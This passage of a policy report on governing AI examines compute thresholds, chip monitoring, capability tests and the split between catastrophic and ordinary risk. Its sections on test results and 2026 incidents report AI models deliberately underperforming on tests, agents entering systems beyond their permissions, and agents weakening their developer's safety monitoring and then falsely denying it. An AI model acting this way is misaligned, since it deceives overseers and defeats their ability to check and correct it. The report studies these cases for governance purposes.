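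In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the computer engineer Samar Ansari grades 20 methods on a scale from usable now to speculative.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which chips a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now | Misses developers that own their data centres |
| Software that sorts computing jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Little evidence that it works against disguised jobs |
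| Power meters | Roughly how much computing a site could have done | Usable now | Cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting large amounts of compute | Near-term | A customer can split the work between providers |
| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | How many operations each chip performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

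The sorting software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative data centres. If a provider ran 1,000 large jobs a month, 20 of them AI training, and the software classified 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it would flag 19 training runs and 49 other jobs. Inspectors would have to follow up all 68 to find the 19, and they might still miss a run that a developer had disguised as a physics simulation.

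A power meter is more useful for ruling sites out. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run about 7,000 chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those chips could do at most 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so the site could not have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP run in that time, whatever its owner declares. A 100-megawatt site could have, but the meter would not show whether it had trained a model or simulated the climate.

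Counters inside the chips would measure computation directly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already counts its own operations, but engineers added the counters for debugging and an owner could tamper with them. One proposed design, with thousands of small security circuits, would take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that installing them in enough data centres would take another four years. If the firms started in January 2027, inspectors could begin to rely on the counters between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least ready.

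A chip registry would show inspectors where to look. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to find it much easier to track new chips, which come from a few factories, than chips that dealers have already sold. Smuggled chips leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to list chips in military data centres. If the world had ten million AI chips, a registry covering 99 per cent of them would still miss 100,000. Working together at full speed, those chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 12 days.

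On site, inspectors could count the chips against the registry and check the monitoring equipment for signs of tampering. If governments trusted none of the monitoring, Barnett proposes that, as a last resort, they switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but each country would lose the benefit of running its existing models.

Current rules rely on much weaker evidence. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all depended on compute figures that companies report, with no independent technical way to check them.

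### How many models each threshold covers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. A California law signed in September 2025 uses the same figure. Some treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Miotti would allow no company to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and Trager and colleagues would require a licence at that level.

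The AI research group Epoch AI keeps a list, running to mid-2025, of 33 public models whose training probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could not decide about 22 more. Only two have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 and, less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from test scores, and those estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

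Only forecasts are available for later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range for the number of models above 10²⁵.

| Threshold | Models above it by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No published count; more than 33, and fewer than the 324 or so above 10²³ | None found |
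| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, with 22 more in doubt | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 with published estimates | About 30 by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and over 200 by the start of 2030 |

The forecasts grow quickly because the compute behind the largest models has been increasing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agency could probably examine 30 models closely, but 200 would take a much larger staff. Belfield proposes raising the threshold over time so that it always covers only a few systems. Ansari cites other researchers who want the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review it regularly.

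### How a fixed threshold ages

Raising the threshold is safe only if the models it no longer covers are harmless, and gains in efficiency make that less likely. Developers keep finding better training methods and data, so a given ability takes less compute each year. If the requirement falls threefold each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now will need 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, after three years. A company could then build a model with that ability and stay below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

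Threefold a year is at the low end of recent estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about that figure from the falling price of running models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit where Barnett works, estimates that the required compute halves every two months. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. His best guess, which includes training after the main run, is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

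The table starts from an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, or about 11,600 chips working for 100 days.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 3 years | Chips for a 100-day run after 3 years | Years until one chip could do it in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1,450 | 13.5 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 430 | 8.5 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10²³ FLOP | 12 | 4 |
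| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1, for about nine days | 2.4 |

Ho's best guess is that 12 chips would be enough by the end of 2029, years before counters inside chips could be widespread. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

The estimates are weak, as Ho stresses. Researchers infer them from small collections of models whose training compute is often a guess, and developers may tune models to do well on the tests that measure progress. Part of the gain also seems to depend on scale. In one experiment, a newer model design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one in a tiny training run, but 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A treaty that capped the size of training runs might therefore also slow efficiency gains. The last column of the table is the least reliable because it assumes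 that the same rate continues down to a single chip.

Some evidence also supports thresholds. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to more compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while shared improvements in method raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. New abilities should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, where a compute threshold works best. But the compute needed for more modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold, so abilities soon spread to smaller runs.

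The same study found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. If the least efficient company needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the most efficient might need only 1.6 × 10²⁴. An inspectorate with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then examine the first company's model but not the second's, although the two are equally capable.

### Training that the threshold misses

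A compute threshold works best when one large training run produces the finished model, but developers increasingly train models further after this main run, called pre-training, for example by rewarding them for correct solutions. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI made GPT-5 by putting more of this later training into a smaller model. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests. A rule can count the later stages too, as California's does, but inspectors would then have to follow a model for months and add up many smaller runs.

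A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every current threshold regime counts training compute and none attaches duties to the compute used when a model runs. Barnett's partial answer is that if a model became dangerous only with enormous amounts of running time, its user would need a large cluster that inspectors already watched.

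Distillation copies abilities from a stronger "teacher" model by training a smaller one on its answers. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance for 3 per cent of the training compute. At the same ratio, a copy of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DistilBERT was tiny by present standards, so the ratio may not carry over, but the copy would fall under the EU's threshold even if it took three times as much compute. A regulator could add the teacher's compute to the copy's if it knew which model the teacher was.

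Open weights cause the greatest difficulty. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it a little more and run it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Even if the owners deleted every copy, governments could not confirm this to one another. The threshold would subject the original developer to inspection, but not the people who later modified the model. Inspection of a dangerous open model therefore has to succeed before release.

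### What a capability test can show

A threshold based on capability would avoid these problems, since it would apply however the developer made the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the most demanding recent capability test. The institute spent five months building a simulated computer network for an imaginary company that does sensitive research, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, this one had no deliberately planted weak route, and the models had to find their own way in without human help.

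GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. From GPT-6.2 Astra's results, we can be 95 per cent confident that it would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an attacker would not need a data centre large enough for an inspectorate to watch.

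Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the result's limits. The institute switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. Nobody was defending the network, so the test did not measure whether the model could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more internal access than the institute intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. But the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one test does not show the most a model can do.

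Negotiators would have to turn such findings into a rule. OpenAI defines its own "Critical" level for hacking partly as the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at that level. A government that wanted to keep such a model from inspectors could argue that a network with no defenders is not well defended. This kind of definition leaves more room for argument than a threshold set as a number of operations. OpenAI had also said, after preliminary tests of Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Negotiators would have to decide whether an uncertain result counts as crossing the threshold.

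Capability tests also become outdated. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier, easier network, in 3 of 10 attempts. By November the Astra models were solving the harder one every time, though the institute had expected that test to last much longer. Once every leading model passes a test, it can't be used to tell which is more dangerous, so an agency with a capability threshold would need a team that continually builds new ones.

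Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This reasoning suits tests that cover only part of a dangerous task, such as written questions about biology. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to manage the rest of the work of making a weapon, but one that can may still be of little help in a laboratory. Passing was the informative result in the UK institute's test because it covered a whole attack. A pass shows that the model can carry out the attack in those conditions, while a failure may mean only that it needed more time or better instructions. Righetti recommends tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps untrained people do the dangerous task.

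Rival states would also have to run these tests without handing over their models. The UN board describes confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that lets a tester and a developer run agreed code on the developer's secret model and the tester's secret questions. Each would learn only the final score. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a government. A fixed set of questions is also a much weaker test than the UK institute's network.

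### When a model scores below the threshold

An inspectorate would spend much of its time confirming that models are not dangerous, which is the task that tests do worst. Testers cannot think of every way a model could do harm, and slightly rewording a question can change the score. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and a document stating that the developer would remove their arithmetic skills if they scored high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far worse than when it had no reason to fail. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, although less reliably than people could, and a model that can do this can behave differently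 when tested.

Developers have incentives to cheat on tests, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars with software that cut pollution only when it detected an emissions test. A company or government could train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests unless the user supplied a password.

A passing result is less reassuring if models can hide their abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors test 100 models, 20 of which have a dangerous ability, and that the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models that do their best. If all 20 do their best, the inspectors will pass 82 models as below the threshold, of which 2, or about 2 per cent, are dangerous. If half of the 20 hide their ability, the test will miss those 10 and one of the others. The inspectors will then pass 91 models, of which 11, or about 12 per cent, are dangerous.

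Testers can often bring out a hidden ability by briefly training the model on the relevant task. This requires the weights, or at least permission to train the model, which is far more access than a company or a rival state would willingly give. An agency that takes hidden abilities seriously therefore has to be more intrusive.

### Who changes the threshold

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms. They treat compute as an "initial filter" (Heim and Koessler's phrase, which Scholefield and colleagues adopt) that selects models for closer testing, and they expect governments to revise the threshold. *Beyond Training* also accepts thresholds for finding models worth examining, but not for governing what happens to a model afterwards.

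Testing models above a compute threshold partly answers the complaint that compute measures risk badly. The tests correct the threshold's false alarms but not its misses, because models below it go untested. To catch some of those, the agency could also examine any model that came close to the best on general tests, however little compute its developer declared. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. That definition adjusts as the state of the art advances, without a vote. But a model that matched GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills would no longer be covered once the leaders were more than a year ahead, even though those skills would be just as useful to an attacker.

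A numerical threshold has to be updated over time. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls by about a third in two months and by nine-tenths in a year. The draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil would have member states review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

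A treaty can let its members change a threshold without renegotiating the whole agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even members who voted against them. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment that governments must ratify. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a short procedure for technical changes. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add such agents to the convention's lists. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. That is fast for a treaty, but if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of nearly 180 in that time.

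A threshold may stay the same even when the procedure for changing it is easy. The IAEA's "significant quantities" are not written into any treaty, yet the agency still uses eight kilograms for plutonium, a disputed figure. The United States and China would probably also insist on a veto over changes to any AI threshold, which would let either of them keep it where it was. To prevent this, governments could agree at the start that the threshold falls by a set factor every year unless members vote to stop it, so that neither country could freeze it alone.

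The harder problem is that a much lower threshold would require inspectors to find small clusters of chips all over the world. Barnett would avoid this by also restricting research that makes training more efficient, which he thinks governments would need to do to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This is very different from inspecting data centres, and governments that had agreed only to those inspections would surely want to renegotiate. Barnett notes that few people can advance the frontier now, which would make monitoring research easier, but that interviews would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

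## Can catastrophic risk be separated from ordinary safety?

A narrow agency would examine the most powerful models but leave most of their faults to national regulators, including any poor medical advice or unfair treatment of job applicants that its inspectors discovered. Critics doubt that this division can work for a technology with so many uses.

### The argument that the risks cannot be separated

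The critics' argument has three premises:

1. One general-purpose model can cause both kinds of harm, often through the same ability.
2. The same tests, records and safeguards bear on both.
3. A fault that is minor in one product can be grave in a system that has wider access or acts on a larger scale.

If these are true, an agency for catastrophic risk must either examine ordinary safety as well or miss part of the danger.

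Critics of the nuclear comparison mainly argue that one model can cause both catastrophic and ordinary harm. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade uranium or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can check for either process. In AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, call AI "the very opposite of nuclear weapons" in one respect, because companies increasingly design it for mass use.

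Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology can be hard to separate, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, bomb material. The IAEA handles this by measuring the uranium, which is easier than judging what a centrifuge is for.

Catastrophic and ordinary risks call for overlapping tests and records. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists the capabilities a country needs against criminal misuse of AI, including adversarial testing, limits on deployment, incident reporting and continuous monitoring, and notes that one capability may help with several kinds of risk. A hospital worried that its chatbot leaks patients' records would want much the same measures.

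*Frontier AI Auditing* compares its list of risks with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. The list covers every incident except those that did not involve a frontier system, such as self-driving car crashes, or did not cause very significant harm. One team of auditors could therefore examine a wide range of serious problems. But the list leaves out small harms and specialised systems, where many ordinary safety problems arise.

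Dividing the work may also leave gaps. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics, which mostly studies injustice and other present harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate dangers from new capabilities. They used an AI model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged from it. Yet researchers in both fields worried about transparency and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a neat bargain such as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment" (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) can leave problems that neither group addresses.

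A treaty creating a narrow agency would contain a similar bargain. Their figures describe research papers, though, and don't show that any regulator missed a danger for this reason. They also accept that such a bargain can help groups with different priorities form a broad coalition, which a treaty needs.

Scale matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. If an agent exceeds its permissions in one task out of 10,000, a firm that gives it 100 tasks a day will see this happen about once every 100 days, while a developer that runs a million tasks a day will see it 100 times a day. If one in a thousand of the developer's lapses affects a hospital or a power company, such a lapse will occur about once every ten days.

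*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligence seizing control, with an "accumulative" one. In the second case, disinformation, surveillance, insecure software and lost jobs gradually weaken economies and political institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Nearly all of those problems count as ordinary safety, so an agency that watched only for a single enormous event would miss them.

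The premises are largely right, but the conclusion follows only if an agency's job has to match the causes of harm, and many regulators' jobs do not. For example, a tax inspector and a food inspector can visit the same restaurant without either needing the other's powers.

### What an AI may say

OpenAI's founders would have let individual countries decide what an AI may say, but some rules about speech also bear on catastrophic risk. The rule that a model must refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is one of the main protections against catastrophe, and an authority that could not test it would be of little use.

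A standard for such refusals would also affect harmless speech. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about biology every day, and 100 of those questions come from people who want to make a weapon. A safeguard that refuses 99 per cent of the dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the others will block 99 dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If an international standard requires 99.9 per cent, and the developer can reach it only by refusing 5 per cent of harmless questions, the safeguard will block about one more dangerous question a day and about 40,000 more harmless ones, from students, doctors and farmers around the world.

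Governments also disagree about what counts as security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A 2024 Chinese technical standard for chatbots lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of commercial secrecy. If negotiators agreed only that an agency should check for "harmful content", a government could ask it to help suppress dissent.

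Separating catastrophic risk from ordinary safety is manageable if the treaty names the weapons it covers. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments have promised not to help other states make such weapons, and since 2004 a UN Security Council resolution has required every country to stop private groups from acquiring them. Countries with very different speech laws accepted both duties and chose their own ways to carry them out. An AI agency could likewise test whether a model gives practical help with a short list of weapons, and leave all other rules on speech to national law. It could publish how often models refuse harmless requests alongside how often they answer dangerous ones, so that governments could see how many more harmless requests a stricter standard would block.

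Some safeguards need not restrict speech. Lehane backs a California bill that would require companies that sell synthetic genes, or the machines that make them, to follow federal screening standards. An attacker who got instructions from a chatbot would still have to obtain the material.

### Who would handle the cases of 2026

Recent incidents are a better guide than hypothetical ones to the division between catastrophic risk and ordinary safety. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government first dated the breach to 18 July 2026, but later reports put it in June, and the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page gives 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the June date, by emailing a department's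 general address.

ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the agent saw no personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the data was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He was more concerned that the agent had "scaled the fence" when nobody had asked it to. Although the harm was that of a minor data breach for Australia to deal with, the agent's behaviour was a small loss of control, one of the dangers a narrow agency would exist to prevent.

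The table sorts this kind of case and four others. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned the hiring tool, an experimental program, after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". ABC News described the monitoring cases in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

| Case | Known harm | National authorities | Narrow international agency |
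|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Slight; no personal data | Criminal inquiry, security of the portal, compensation | Only if developers must report agents that exceed their permissions |
| OpenAI and Anthropic models leave test environments and enter other organisations' systems | Breaches at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and three other organisations | Help for the victims; prosecution or fines | Checks whether the developers met agreed rules on containment |
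| OpenAI agents weaken the company's safety monitoring | None reported | Little, since there is no outside victim | Checks the monitoring and the report |
| Chatbots harm children | Many reported cases | Everything | Nothing |
| Hiring tool marks down women | Biased ratings of applicants | Everything, under discrimination law | Nothing |

The size of the harm is a poor guide to which cases the agency should handle. The monitoring cases hurt nobody outside OpenAI, yet they are probably the most relevant, because developers who cannot rely on their monitoring may not notice more serious behaviour. The agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

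Many harms to children can be separated from catastrophic risk because checking the safeguards against them takes different expertise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI affected children, and finds that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate the most commonly documented routes to harm. It recommends remedies including age checks, limits on product design, and proof of consent before someone's likeness is used in an image. Inspectors who specialise in training runs and cyberattacks would be the wrong people to check these measures. Press reports do not show how common each harm is, but they do show that much of the trouble lies in the product around the model.

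A law that defines catastrophic risk by the damage done can miss early warnings. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is not clear that either clause would cover the Medicare breach. Speaking of earlier incidents with OpenAI's agents, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

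OpenAI has acknowledged that some episodes do not look like security incidents but "could provide insight into AI behavior and future risks", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Lehane wants developers to promptly notify another organisation when a model, during development or testing, gets past that organisation's security and materially accesses its protected systems. That rule would cover the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere, but not an agent that weakens its own developer's monitoring, because there is no outside organisation to notify.

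Australia's response has been national. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. The review also sets out options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could matter because ordinary hacking laws usually require that a person meant to break in. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a national AI safety regulator.

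That regulator could penalise OpenAI's conduct in Australia but would have no right to inspect a laboratory in California. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that such cross-border problems may make national regulation ineffective even inside the country that passes it. But Australia's immediate problem was learning of the breach late, and a common duty to notify would have solved much of that without a global regulator for every kind of harm.

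### The European Union already covers both

The narrow proposals usually have a global and a national level, but the EU handles part of catastrophic risk at a level in between. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to include serious effects on public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Companies that sign a voluntary code to help them comply must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A narrow global agency would probably want to cover the first three as well, but manipulation is closer to consumer protection and rules on speech.

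The Act makes a division similar to the one in the narrow proposals. It lists hiring software as a high-risk use and leaves most of the checking to national authorities. But if one company makes both a general-purpose model and the product built on it, the AI Office can supervise the product too. Legislators evidently saw less reason to divide supervision when the same company made both.

The first practical test of this separation came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions in 2026. The EU AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. An international inspectorate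 would ask about the same things.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

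The companies may argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this. The dispute is mainly about when a model comes under the law rather than how dangerous it is. An agency for catastrophic risk would need authority over models still in the laboratory, because a system could escape its developer's control before release. OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have given an agency that authority, since it covered development "efforts" as well as finished systems.

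### A line around obligations

Supporters of a narrow agency can accept that catastrophic and ordinary risks have common causes and still keep the agency's job small. Governments would give it a short list of obligations to verify, rather than asking it to prevent every catastrophe. Inspectors would check whether a developer had met each obligation, without having to judge whether a particular fault might one day lead to disaster.

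| Obligation | What inspectors would check | Ordinary issue it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Declare training runs above the threshold | Computing records and chips | Almost none |
| Protect the weights from theft | Access to the computers that store them | Security of customers' data |
| Test for listed dangerous abilities | That the tests took place, and their results | Refusals of harmless questions |
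| Report models that exceed their permissions or interfere with monitoring | Incident reports and activity logs | Privacy of the people in the logs |
| Stop when a model crosses an agreed limit | That the work has stopped | Loss of the model's benefits |

Under the reporting duty, OpenAI might have had to notify both the agency and Australia within, say, 72 hours of discovering the Medicare breach. The agency would have asked why the AI agent exceeded its permissions and where else the same model was running, while Australia would have asked what the agent had seen and whether anyone had broken the law. Both could have used the same logs for their separate inquiries.

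Klyman and Piliero reject the nuclear model but support this approach. They think agreements on conduct last longer than agreements on technology. They cite the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and to warn each other in advance. Neither had to give up any ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest adapting the warnings to cover dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

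Governments would still need a principle for choosing the obligations. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends rules based on technical measures, such as compute, only if laws that apply to any technology cannot deal with the risk; the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself; and the benefits of the rule exceed its harms.

Amazon's hiring tool would fail the first condition, because a law against sex discrimination applies whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. Help with a biological weapon would meet it, since a lawsuit after a pandemic would be useless. An agent's escape from a test environment is harder to classify. Victims could rely on ordinary law, but no ordinary law requires a developer to tell other countries about the escape, so at least the duty to report would qualify.

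Some critics' recommendations also fit a narrow agency better than a wide one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that international institutions and national policies already govern almost every area where people might use AI, from consumer products to bank loans. If so, a global AI body has no need to cover them. The article opposes even a narrow agency modelled on the IAEA, on the grounds that AI is too easy to copy. This objection is about whether inspection can work, so it would apply equally to an agency with a wider remit.

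### Overlap in the nuclear system

Nuclear inspectors and safety regulators often deal with the same material. In September 1999, workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, poured about 16 kg of uranium into a tank with a safe limit of 2.4 kg, starting a chain reaction that killed two of them. The plant's uranium was under IAEA safeguards, but none had gone missing, so inspectors had no reason to object based on the accounts. Both systems depended on weighing uranium, but safeguards were meant to detect whether any had left the plant, while safety rules limited how much could be in one place.

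The accident shows both the reason for a narrow remit and its weakness. Preventing fatal accidents was the job of the national regulator, not the safeguards inspectors, and the regulator failed. Narrow verification is safe only if a competent body handles the other risks. This is a bigger problem for AI, since many countries have no regulator able to examine a frontier model.

Nuclear governance also uses both regional and global inspectors. Euratom, the European atomic energy community, has its own safeguards inspectors and issues binding rules on radiation protection and reactor safety. The IAEA and Euratom agreed in the 1970s to coordinate their inspections, and in 1992 they agreed to share more of the work to avoid duplication. A global AI agency could reach a similar arrangement with the EU's AI Office, so that companies would not have to produce the same evidence twice.

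Nuclear safety officials rate events on a scale from 0 to 7, based on failures of protective systems as well as injuries and radiation. A 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellòs plant released no radiation but rates a 3 because it disabled several safety systems. On a comparable scale for AI, the incident in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring could rank above a data breach with many more victims.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that researchers look to the IAEA for ideas about international monitoring, and to national regulators of nuclear power for ideas about licensing, audits and liability. She argues that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, partly because it shows what will not work. The division between international monitoring and national regulation is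 easier to borrow than the methods of inspection, because it does not depend on AI resembling uranium.

### The objections that remain

A list of obligations does not answer Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulation. No inspector could verify that AI was weakening a country's institutions, and no treaty sets a limit on how weak they may become. If she is right, governments will need strong ordinary regulation as well as inspectors, and a narrow agency will not be a complete defence against existential risk. Her argument does not show that inspectors would do the wider job well, and it is a scenario built from systems analysis, with no estimate of how likely the collapse it describes is.

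Catastrophic risk is hardest to separate from ordinary safety when an agency can do more than verify. A model that can break into computer networks can also help a hospital find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. An inspector can report that the model has crossed an agreed limit without considering the hospital. But an authority that can restrict the model's release, as OpenAI's founders proposed in 2023, has to decide whether preventing attacks is worth losing such uses, and its decision will affect medicine, business and education in every country. The inseparability argument is therefore much stronger against that kind of authority than against a body that only checks and reports.

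The obligations can also conflict with ordinary law. Suppose a privacy rule requires a company to delete its users' records after 30 days, but inspectors need its AI agents' logs kept for a year. In the Medicare case, 12 weeks passed between the June breach and OpenAI's notice to the government. Under a strict 30-day rule, the logs that explained the breach might have been deleted before anyone in Australia knew to ask for them. A treaty would have to say which rule prevails, or require companies to remove personal details from the logs and keep the rest.

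Governments may disagree about which cases are catastrophic. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that countries act together only after they agree that a danger is credible and how to define it. Existing definitions differ widely. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for harm that affects about a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people.

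Listed obligations avoid most of this dispute, because a company must declare a large training run whatever anyone expects to result from it. The duty to report incidents still leaves some room for dispute, since a developer could describe an agent's intrusion as an ordinary software fault, and its government might agree in order to keep foreign inspectors out. The treaty could make companies report doubtful cases to both the agency and the national regulator, but someone would still have to decide which of them took charge. If the agency decided, it would be setting the limits of its own authority.

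## Would governments accept a narrow body, and would it stay narrow?

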